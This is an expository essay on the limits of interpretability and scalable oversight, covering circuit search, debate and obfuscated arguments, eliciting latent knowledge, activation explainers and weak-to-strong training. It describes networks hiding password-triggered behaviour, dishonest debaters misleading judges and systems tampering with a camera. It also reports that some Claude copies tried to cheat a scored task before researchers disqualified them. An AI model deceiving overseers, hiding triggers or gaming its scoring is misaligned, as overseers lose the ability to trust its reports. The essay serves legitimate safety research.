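Two equal values cancel out under XOR, so the output is always y. The circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 also gives y, and removing any one of them breaks it. Yet part 1 would be enough by itself, because parts 2 and 3 only cancel each other. To be sure of finding the smallest circuit, a researcher may have to consider removing every combination of parts, and a network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ combinations. (Parts 2 and 4 together also give y, so even a proof that a circuit matches the network on every input doesn't rule out its rivals.)

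Intractability describes the worst case, meaning that any fast method will fail on some networks. Proofs of intractability typically construct such networks on purpose, by encoding a hard puzzle in the weights, and training might rarely produce anything similar. One algorithm that Hadad and colleagues use includes a step that is intractable in general, but they note that modern solvers often complete it efficiently. Even so, it would be wrong to conclude that trained networks are easy to analyze, especially if someone might have designed a network to resist inspection.

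Researchers can also aim for an easier goal, which Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit: one that works and contains at least one part it can't do without. Finding one is quick. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so if a researcher removes parts in a fixed order, the circuit must stop working at some step. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a step in about ten checks for a network of 1,000 parts. Hadad and colleagues' method may need on the order of a million checks to ensure that no single part is superfluous. But a quasi-minimal circuit can be nearly as large as the network. In the toy example, parts 1 to 5 form a quasi-minimal circuit.

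These results are mainly about finding circuits. Checking a finished circuit on a fixed list of inputs is easy, but checking that it works on all inputs, or that no smaller one exists, can be very hard too. (Interactive proofs and debate are attempts to let a weaker checker rely on a stronger system for such claims.)

### Must a short explanation be wrong somewhere?

A 2025 result called the Complexity Gap Theorem seems to set a more basic limit. According to Cheng's (2026) summary in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs.

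If "simpler" means shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the model's answers, it is almost true by definition that a simpler explanation must differ from the model's answer on some input. An explanation that matched the model on every input would itself be such a program, so it could not be shorter than the shortest one.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of weights. The networks of Gross and colleagues each have about 8,300 weights, but "output the largest number" would fully describe the behaviour of one that never made a mistake. At 99.92% accuracy, the rule mispredicts the network's output on roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. An explanation that also covered those inputs would have to be longer.

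The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how many inputs an explanation gets wrong or how important they are. In the earlier example, a network follows a simple rule except when triggered by a secret password of eight lower-case letters. Describing the password takes about 38 bits, so an explanation could leave out the only dangerous behaviour and be less than five bytes too short. An auditor can't use the theorem to detect the omission, because no general method can calculate the length of the shortest program.

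The theorem also applies only to explanations meant to predict every answer. Proving something about a network doesn't require a complete description of it. The claim "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs" is short and exactly true, and a safety claim such as "this network never reveals the password" could be too.

### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng goes further, arguing that the valuable capabilities of large language models are precisely those that no human-readable rules can fully capture. His main argument is a proof by contradiction:

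1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a type of program built from if-then rules.
4. Expert systems are known to be weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't capture everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

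The argument fails because "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers every possible set of readable rules, but the evidence for step 4 comes from systems people built by interviewing experts, mainly in the 1980s. Those systems were weaker than today's models, but this doesn't show that no better set of rules exists. If any written instructions count as rules, the model's own weights and arithmetic are a counterexample, since they reproduce its behaviour exactly. If they don't count because nobody can read them, Cheng still needs an argument that every readable set would perform worse than the model.

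Even if the argument worked, it would show only that some of a model's capabilities lie beyond the rules, not that everything valuable does or that everything unexplained is valuable. In the networks that find the largest number, the accuracy comes from the explained part. When Gross and colleagues removed a small component that their explanation treats as unimportant, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

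Cheng also argues that rules are discrete, while skills depend on many continuous quantities that all affect one another. His example is a cook whose best wrist angle depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on the previous cut. But the planets also affect one another continuously, and people can use a few equations to calculate their orbits as precisely as they need. Language models also run on digital computers, which handle only discrete numbers.

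He adds that a model could not explain itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But that theorem concerns which statements about arithmetic a formal system can prove. It doesn't stop a program from containing a full description of itself, and some programs print their own code.

A weaker version of Cheng's claim is plausible. A model that knows millions of unrelated facts can't have a short complete description, and much of its usefulness may come from those facts. Cheng still sees value in interpretability research that explains parts of a model and reduces the most dangerous blind spots.

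### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has looked for a kind of assurance that doesn't require assuming the worst about everything unexplained. In 2022, its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea of a heuristic argument in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. Such an argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong, and new arguments can change the estimate.

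Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether a number is prime had no bearing on whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime in about one in 190 cases. But a prime that large is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. That raises the estimate to about one in 95. Taking divisibility by three into account lowers it to about one in 127. None of these steps proves anything about the actual primes, but each improves the estimate by using a real connection between the two numbers.

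For the 10,000 small errors in the earlier example, a heuristic argument would give a typical total of 1 instead of a worst case of 100, unless someone had found a reason for the errors to point in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with such heuristic guarantees as one way around their main obstacle. An explanation of a network would then be a list of the connections that matter, with everything else counted as noise.

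Such estimates are difficult to define exactly. Someone who wants a network to look safe could mention only the connections that favour it, so the estimation procedure needs some protection against selective arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not find a general procedure that meets all their requirements.

Heuristic arguments also seem better suited to accidental errors than to hidden behaviour. A secret trigger is a connection that somebody arranged or that training produced, and if no argument includes it, the estimate will wrongly imply that the network is safe. Proof doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can prove that a network never misbehaves if a trigger makes it misbehave. ARC has therefore also proposed using explanations to monitor a network while it runs. If the usual explanation doesn't account for how the network reached an answer, the monitor would flag that answer,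 even if nobody knew about the trigger beforehand.

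## What a weaker interpreter would need in order to check a stronger system

A monitor that flags unexplained answers needs an explanation of the usual ones. For a large language model, the only system able to write that explanation may be another large model, and people or a smaller model that they trust would have to check it. How well they can do this depends on the way in which they are weaker than the target model:

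- They may have less computation. They could follow every step of the target model's work but can't afford to.
- They may have less skill at the target model's tasks, like someone who loses every game to a chess program.
- They may lack the target model's concepts. A doctor from 1700 could not have checked a diagnosis that mentions a virus, however much time he had.

An interpreter can be weaker than a system in one way but not in another. A chess player who loses to a program still knows what checkmate is and can confirm that the program has achieved it. A mathematician is slower at arithmetic than a pocket calculator but has the concept of a prime number, which the calculator lacks.

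### Why checking may be enough

To find the factors of 8,051, someone could divide it by each prime number in turn. The 23rd division, by 83, gives exactly 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. Nobody is known to have factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, but a laptop could check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly.

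A weaker interpreter can check explanations it could never have produced only if explanations of networks are easier to check than to produce. It also relies on its access to the target model, since it can read every weight and activation and repeat any experiment. Few sciences have access this good. A neuroscientist, for example, cannot return a mouse's brain to exactly the state it was in before an experiment.

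Such access helps only an interpreter that has enough computation to run the target model. An interpreter with less can't repeat even one experiment, so "less computation" has to mean less than it took to find the explanation. Some checks would still take a lot of computation. Knocking out every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 experiments, and knocking out every group of three takes 487,344.

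An interpreter can also have all the numbers without understanding them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that sends its operator everything its camera and laser scanner record. The operator has the same data as the drone's AI system but can't interpret the laser measurements, so the system may have a much better idea of the shapes around the drone.

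### How explanations differ from factors

The factors of 8,051 are easy to check because they are short, anyone who can multiply understands them, and multiplying them shows whether they are correct. An explanation of a network may be long and hard for the weaker interpreter to understand, and there may be no test that shows whether it is correct.

Some of the results on proofs and circuits suggest that a short explanation may not exist. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks to predict how biological systems behave. People might then know nothing about these networks except that they predict well. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only predicts the fold.

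Even a short explanation, such as "this neuron detects deception", works only for readers who already understand the concepts it uses. If the target model has concepts that people have no words for, the explainer has to build them up from simpler ones, and the explanation may become too long to check.

Finally, an explanation can be correct at every step and still be incomplete. Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that 8,051 has factors other than 1 and itself. To confirm that 8,053 has no such factors, a checker who can only divide has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is as much work as looking for a factor. There are quicker proofs for large primes, but the checker would need to know some number theory to follow them. Many safety claims about networks are also claims that something is absent. An interpreter could confirm that each of the 26 heads in the repeated-name circuit works as described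 and still not know whether some other part of GPT-2 small responds to a secret password.

All of this becomes harder if the system that writes the explanation wants to mislead the checker.

### Interactive proofs and debate

A checker can question a system as well as read its explanation. In an interactive proof, the checker asks a more powerful prover, which it doesn't trust, questions that the prover probably couldn't all answer correctly if its claim were false. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man holds the balls behind his back, secretly decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls were identical, the friend would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The man can therefore confirm that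 the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference. He can't confirm that they differ in colour, because his friend may be telling them apart by something else, such as a scratch.

In debate, two provers argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

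The debaters narrow the argument down, so the judge doesn't have to follow all of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author goes through the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that relies on an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version. The judge only has to look up the version. If each round halves the disputed part, an argument of a million steps shrinks to a single step in 20 rounds. A debate about a network could end in an experiment instead, such as disabling an attention head that the critic says the explanation has overlooked.

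*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by the smallest number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and suggests that very few human judgments may be enough even for complex tasks. This measure leaves out the debaters' work.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Halving the argument works only if the honest debater knows which half contains the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often give an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where the mistake is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

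Their simplest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. A standard test quickly shows that it does, without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below a certain number and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could factor RSA-2048. Guessing rarely leads to the mistake, because the debaters keep splitting the claims into smaller ranges, and almost none of these ranges contain a factor.

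The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest side's proof that the test works must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and nearly every step he checks in either is correct.

Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could learn to recognise this particular argument, because it looks very different from the proof. But they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no easy way to distinguish these from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any of many steps could ruin them. If an argument has 60 such steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it has about a 55% chance of containing no mistakes.

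Irving and colleagues assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the judge can then oversee computations it could not feasibly perform itself. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps a human could judge. For a program, this would mean documenting every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

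### Estimating instead of finding

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's errors, but only if it named their direction correctly.

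Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore gains little from a false claim, even though nobody has found the mistake.

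An honest prover can count on winning only if it has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Otherwise the estimator could defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can, on average, win against false claims even if the argument for them is unstable, so the method errs on the side of rejecting true claims. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability differently.) The number of subclaims must also be small, because the proven bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim.

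Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a short account of the method, objected that the method does not solve the original examples. The problem in those examples was to tell honest but fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and the new rules reject both. For instance, they reject a proof that fails if any step is wrong, because it isn't stable. Her objection seems right, and Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

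Irving also explained that the two debaters need similar abilities, because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't counter. A weak interpreter therefore can't act as the estimator. It can be the judge, but it needs a second strong model to argue against the first. Its judgments also have to be reliable, because the theory treats them as the truth.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler rules that handle the same class of problems, and its main example shows why stability matters. Suppose an explainer argues that a claim is true because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie.

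The debate then moves to the chosen paper, whose reliability may depend on other evidence. With five such levels, one debate has about a 1 in 900 chance of ending at a false claim, so 3,000 debates would very probably find one. Checking everything at the lowest level would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

Suppose the explainer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If one of those 50 doesn't, there is no majority, but the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues let the opponent object that such an argument is too sensitive. The explainer then loses, even if the claim is true.

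The claim that an explanation leaves nothing out is extremely sensitive in this sense. If an explainer examines each of a network's 1,000 parts and concludes that none responds to a secret password, a single exception makes the conclusion false. Checking one part at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding that exception. Under these rules, the explainer would lose with this argument even if every part were harmless. It would need different evidence, such as several independent tests that would each probably have revealed an exception.

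Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better on these problems if the judge is a black box, meaning the rules can use the judge's answers but not any known pattern in them. Further progress would therefore require knowing more about how people judge.

### The diamond in the vault

Debate also depends on steps the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often rightly 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check. Their confidence may rest on concepts they have learned to trust through experience.

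Christiano and colleagues examine this problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video still looks good. But a system that predicts this video correctly must have taken the tampering into account, so the information is somewhere in its activations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report such information truthfully.

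The obvious approach is to attach a reporter, an additional part of the network, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations that they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result. A direct translator finds the information about the diamond in the model's activations and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer:

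| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can't include a correctly labelled case of undetectable fakery, because the people who write the labels would get it wrong. The two reporters give the same answers in all other cases, so their training error is identical. If people sometimes mislabel cases, training even favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

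Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to make training favour the translator, and found a possible failure in nearly all of them. For example, one person could secretly tamper with the camera in a way that others wouldn't think of, and then label the case correctly. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who considers every trick that people know. Giving people AI assistants, trained through debate or similar methods, would help them check more, but there would still be a limit. Even if debate worked perfectly, the vault's system might have learned something about transistors that people and their assistants could discover only with far more computation.

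Another idea is to prefer simple reporters. This might favor a translator, which only needs to know how each human concept appears in the target model, over a human simulator, which has to include a model of how people think. But if the target model represents the world as atoms, translating this into "diamond" and "room" could be more complicated than simulating a person. In the worst case, nothing in the model corresponds to a diamond in any straightforward way.

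Christiano and colleagues were still fairly optimistic, partly because checking a match between the model's parts and familiar objects might again be easier than finding one. If people could watch the model's internal computation, the correct match might be obvious once somebody proposed it. They wrote that people's understanding might "click into place". But they weren't satisfied, because they could not yet describe how people would recognise the correct match for any model they might face.

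Friedl and colleagues later proved that no training strategy based only on feedback and behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Training may instead produce a system that gives the answers its evaluators would accept as true. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from a report that doesn't mention sunshine. The developers can't observe the sunshine either, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it.

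In this proof, the developers can ask about every fact by name, so the difficulty arises even when the system has no concepts they lack. Training may still happen to produce an honest system, but the theorem shows that methods relying on behaviour alone cannot guarantee one. The theorem does not settle whether inspecting a reporter's internals could reveal whether it is honest.

### Classifiers that behave identically

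Samuel Marks has proposed a simpler problem for testing whether a model's internals can help. Suppose two classifiers give the same answer on every example an interpreter has, but one uses the intended property and the other uses something that happens to accompany it. The interpreter can't tell them apart by their answers, so it has to look at how each classifier arrives at them.

Marks and colleagues solved an easy case, involving a single classifier that they built on Pythia-70M to recognise people's professions from texts. Profession and gender always went together in the training texts, so the classifier could use either. On texts where the two were independent, its predictions matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62% of the time.

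To correct the classifier without labels from those other texts, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to its answers, and judged that 55 were about gender. When they switched these off, accuracy for profession rose to 89%. Retraining the last layer then raised it to 93%, which matched a classifier trained on texts where gender and profession were independent.

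This required no special skill at the task, because the features were easy to recognise for anyone with a concept of gender. The two reporters for the vault would be much harder to tell apart. A translator might use a feature for "this is true", and a human simulator one for "people would believe this", but both features respond the same way in every case that people understand. An interpreter who identifies features by the texts that activate them therefore still has the original problem of telling the reporters apart, and Marks expects his method to fail here. He suggests also examining how a feature interacts with other features.

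Marks is more hopeful about detecting tampering with measurements. A classifier that reports what the camera will show has to depend on information about the camera for every input, even when nobody has tampered with it, whereas a classifier that tracks the diamond itself does not. An interpreter could test for this dependence by changing the parts of the network that represent the camera and seeing whether the answer changes. Somebody would have to find those parts, but the interpreter would not have to understand how a thief could fool the camera.

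## Experiments with weaker explainers, judges and auditors

Debate and similar schemes rely on an interpreter that is weaker than the target model. In most experiments so far, though, the interpreter has been stronger or about equally strong. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, its newest model at the time, to explain single neurons in GPT-2, which was four years older. The procedure, as Barez and colleagues describe it, separates producing an explanation from checking it:

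1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and guesses what the neuron responds to, for instance Python code that reads or writes files.
2. A simulator, which is another language model, sees only this guess and predicts how active the neuron will be on new text.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

An explanation can fail this test because the real activations are ground truth for when the neuron is active, but they don't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's signal. We also learn little about weak interpreters, since GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2. But simulating a neuron from an explanation looks easier than writing the explanation. The simulator only has to understand the explanation and recognise the words it applies to, so a weaker model with the right concepts might be able to do it.

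### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model is better at explaining itself than other models are. They trained several explainers on three tasks:

- **Describing features.** The explainer receives a direction from the target's activation space, inserted where a word would normally go, and says what kind of input activates it.
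- **Predicting the effect of a swap.** The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers insert an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer will change, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

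The last two tasks have exact ground truth because the researchers could run the target and observe the result. For features, they relied on labels written by another automatic procedure, and many of those labels were poor. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label was about technical computing terms, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. Of 100 zero-scoring descriptions that the researchers examined, only about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer.

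The target for the first task was Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The middle column below shows how well descriptions of new features matched the labels, from 0 to 100. The last column shows the simulator's correlation, multiplied by 100, on a harder test in which explainers trained only on features had to describe whole activations.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
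|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained further for chat) | 77 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |

On whole activations, the model with 70 billion weights did worse than the target itself and even the crude method in the last row. But the large model and the target tied when a simulator scored the descriptions of new features.

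In these results, having activations similar to the target's mattered more than being the same model. The previous version of Llama did as well as the target, and its activations were almost the same (97% similar by one measure). When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, a version of it trained to follow instructions scored 57 on new features, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.

The large Llama was also at a disadvantage because its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so the researchers had to add a layer to translate the target's activations for it. The score on whole activations was 13 when this layer started from random numbers, and 34 when the researchers first trained it to match the two models' activations. A better translation might raise the score further, so we can't conclude that a larger model must be worse at explaining a smaller one.

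For the other two tasks, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each tried to explain both models. The table shows how often their predictions were exactly right.

| Target and task | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, swaps | 64% | 54% |
| Qwen, hints | 83% | 58% |
| Llama, swaps | 49% | 42% |
| Llama, hints | 64% | 57% |

Training mattered a lot, since an untrained Qwen correctly predicted only 5% of its own swaps and 9% of its own hints. Qwen was the better explainer overall, but Llama predicted its own behaviour better than Qwen did.

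Li, Guo and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, but much of it doesn't seem to come from reading the target's internals. When they withheld the inserted activation, Qwen still predicted 60% of its own swaps correctly, more than Llama did with the activation. Similarly, Llama predicted 45% of its own swaps without the activation, while Qwen predicted 42% of Llama's with it. The hint task involves no activations. An explainer with nearly the same weights as the target can apparently work out what it would answer itself, and the target usually gives the same answer.

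### Reading the target or remembering

An auditor needs to know whether an explainer's answers draw on the target or only on the explainer itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two methods that answer questions about an activation. Patchscopes inserts the activation into a copy of a model, and LIT does the same after training the copy to answer such questions. On a common benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text and no activations, so a good score on this benchmark is no evidence that a method reads anything beyond the text.

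The researchers tested whether the explainer was reading answers from the target or recalling them from its own training. They made up people and trained only the target on their biographies, so they knew every correct answer and the explainer could not have learned them elsewhere. In one version, the facts fitted what a person's name suggests, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. When they made up the facts too, both methods scored zero on every question.

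They also tried the opposite, teaching made-up facts to the explainer. On average, LIT gave the right answer 24% of the time if the target had also learned the facts and 27% if the target had never been given them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the answers were probably right by chance, but whether the target had learned the facts evidently made no difference.

This helps explain the advantage of self-explanation. A copy stores the same information as the target, so its answers will usually be correct even if it doesn't use the activation. That stops working when further training changes the target, so anyone using a copy as an explainer would need to make a new one after each round of training. They would still not know which answers came from the activation.

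These models were small, and more heavily trained explainers may do better, but there is some evidence against this. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which agents had to predict how a model would behave in different circumstances. Tools that read activations gave the agents no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

### Access or independence

An explainer from another model family doesn't share the target's memorized information, but it may not be able to read the target's activations. When Ministral, a Mistral model, used LIT to read Llama's activations, it answered 0 to 20% of questions correctly, depending on the topic, compared with 41 to 84% when Llama read its own.

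Developers usually choose access and start the explainer as a copy of the target model. This is true of NLAs and of activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle and the target have the same weights except for two small add-ons. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also uses a lightly retrained copy of the target.

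An explainer copied from the target is as strong as the target, so copying removes the capability gap that a weaker interpreter was meant to cope with. People who don't trust the target to describe itself honestly also have little reason to trust the copy. Retraining the copy as an explainer may remove any tendency to mislead, but somebody would have to verify that too.

A copy may also have the same blind spots as the target. Suppose an explainer is wrong 10% of the time, and a checker overlooks 10% of errors. If the two have unrelated weaknesses, people will accept a wrong explanation in 1% of cases. If the checker overlooks exactly the errors the explainer tends to make, the figure could be as high as 10%.

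Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are, but they used exam answers rather than explanations of model internals. They counted only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce, and treated two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In the main experiment, nine language models graded other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the researchers' answer key. Every judge accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen got 41% of a multiple-choice version of the questions right and Llama got 51%.

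Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. A model from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems, and perhaps less independent each year. Their data are from early 2025 and don't cover mistakes about a network's internals, which might follow a different pattern.

Barez and colleagues recommend generating automatic explanations with several different explainers and having people review the cases where the explainers disagree. This is sensible, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the explainers make.

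The trade-off between access to the target and independence from it is easier for a checker than for an explainer. A checker can find out whether a hint changed the target's answer by deleting the hint and running the target again, without sharing any of the target's memories. A copy of the target could therefore suggest explanations, and an independent checker could test them. Li, Guo and colleagues themselves say that researchers should validate a model's self-explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. But an experiment like deleting the hint can test an explanation only if the explanation predicts the result.

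### Weak teachers and weak judges

Most of the evidence on weaker supervisors comes from experiments in which they deal only with a stronger model's outputs. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained strong models on answers written by weaker ones, and the students did better than their teachers. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

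gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score for the student − teacher's score)

If a teacher scores 60%, its student might reach 75% when trained on the teacher's answers and 80% when trained on correct ones. The student has then recovered three quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more from teachers whose mistakes were less like their own.

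Claude has since worked on this problem. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for another five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

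Their best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which they had not used while developing it. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

Some copies of Claude also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer without using the teacher. Another was supposed to have the student predict whether programs were correct, but ran the programs instead. The researchers noticed and disqualified these attempts, so in this case people could still check the work of a model that had outperformed them.

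The result of 0.97 is impressive, but Claude could send each idea to a server that scored it using correct answers. People who supervise a model on questions that only the model can answer won't have such a server. Even if weak-to-strong training works and the student gives better answers than its teacher could, the teacher still can't tell which of them are right, so the training isn't a form of checking.

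Judging debates is closer to checking. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied debates between strong models, with weaker models as judges. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) counts this approach among the methods that use competition to bring out information a weaker judge might miss. How much weaker the judge can be before the approach fails is a separate question.

### Climbing in small steps

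Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight depends on the capability gap between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They treated oversight as a game between the two and gave each an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. In their model, a player below a certain level of general ability can't do the task at all. Above that level, its rating at a particular oversight game rises steadily with its general ability, until more ability no longer helps.

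A large gap might be manageable if people cross it gradually. They could use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, they would trust the stronger model too and let it oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They fitted their model to four games and calculated how often the procedure would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. (In chess, a player who is 400 points ahead can expect about ten points out of eleven.)

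| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances are lower still for stronger systems. These figures are calculated from fitted curves, and real oversight may be easier or harder than these games. Even so, a chance of about 52% in the best case would be far too low for a system that could do serious harm.

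Small steps don't remove the problem, because the risks add up. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Taking smaller steps helps only if it reduces the risk per step by more than it increases the number of steps. If each of twenty steps has a 97.5% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is still about 60%. At 99% per step, it is 82%. People could also use two overseers at every step, so that a step fails only if both miss the problem. If the overseers are independent and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that ten steps all succeed rises to 97.5%. If both always miss the same problems, it stays at 60%, so the benefit of a second overseer depends heavily on how similar the models' mistakes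 are.

Small steps might also help an interpreter that reads internals. Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's activations almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, so a model could perhaps read its immediate successor well. This probably depends on the successor having the same design and similar training. The 70-billion-weight Llama model is in the same family, but its activations were only 21% similar to the small model's, even after translation.

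### Assistants trained only for oversight

The research organisation Transluce, which studied self-explanation with MIT, hopes to avoid part of the capability gap by training assistants that are superhuman only at helping people oversee AI systems. Such an assistant could be much smaller than the models it helps to oversee.

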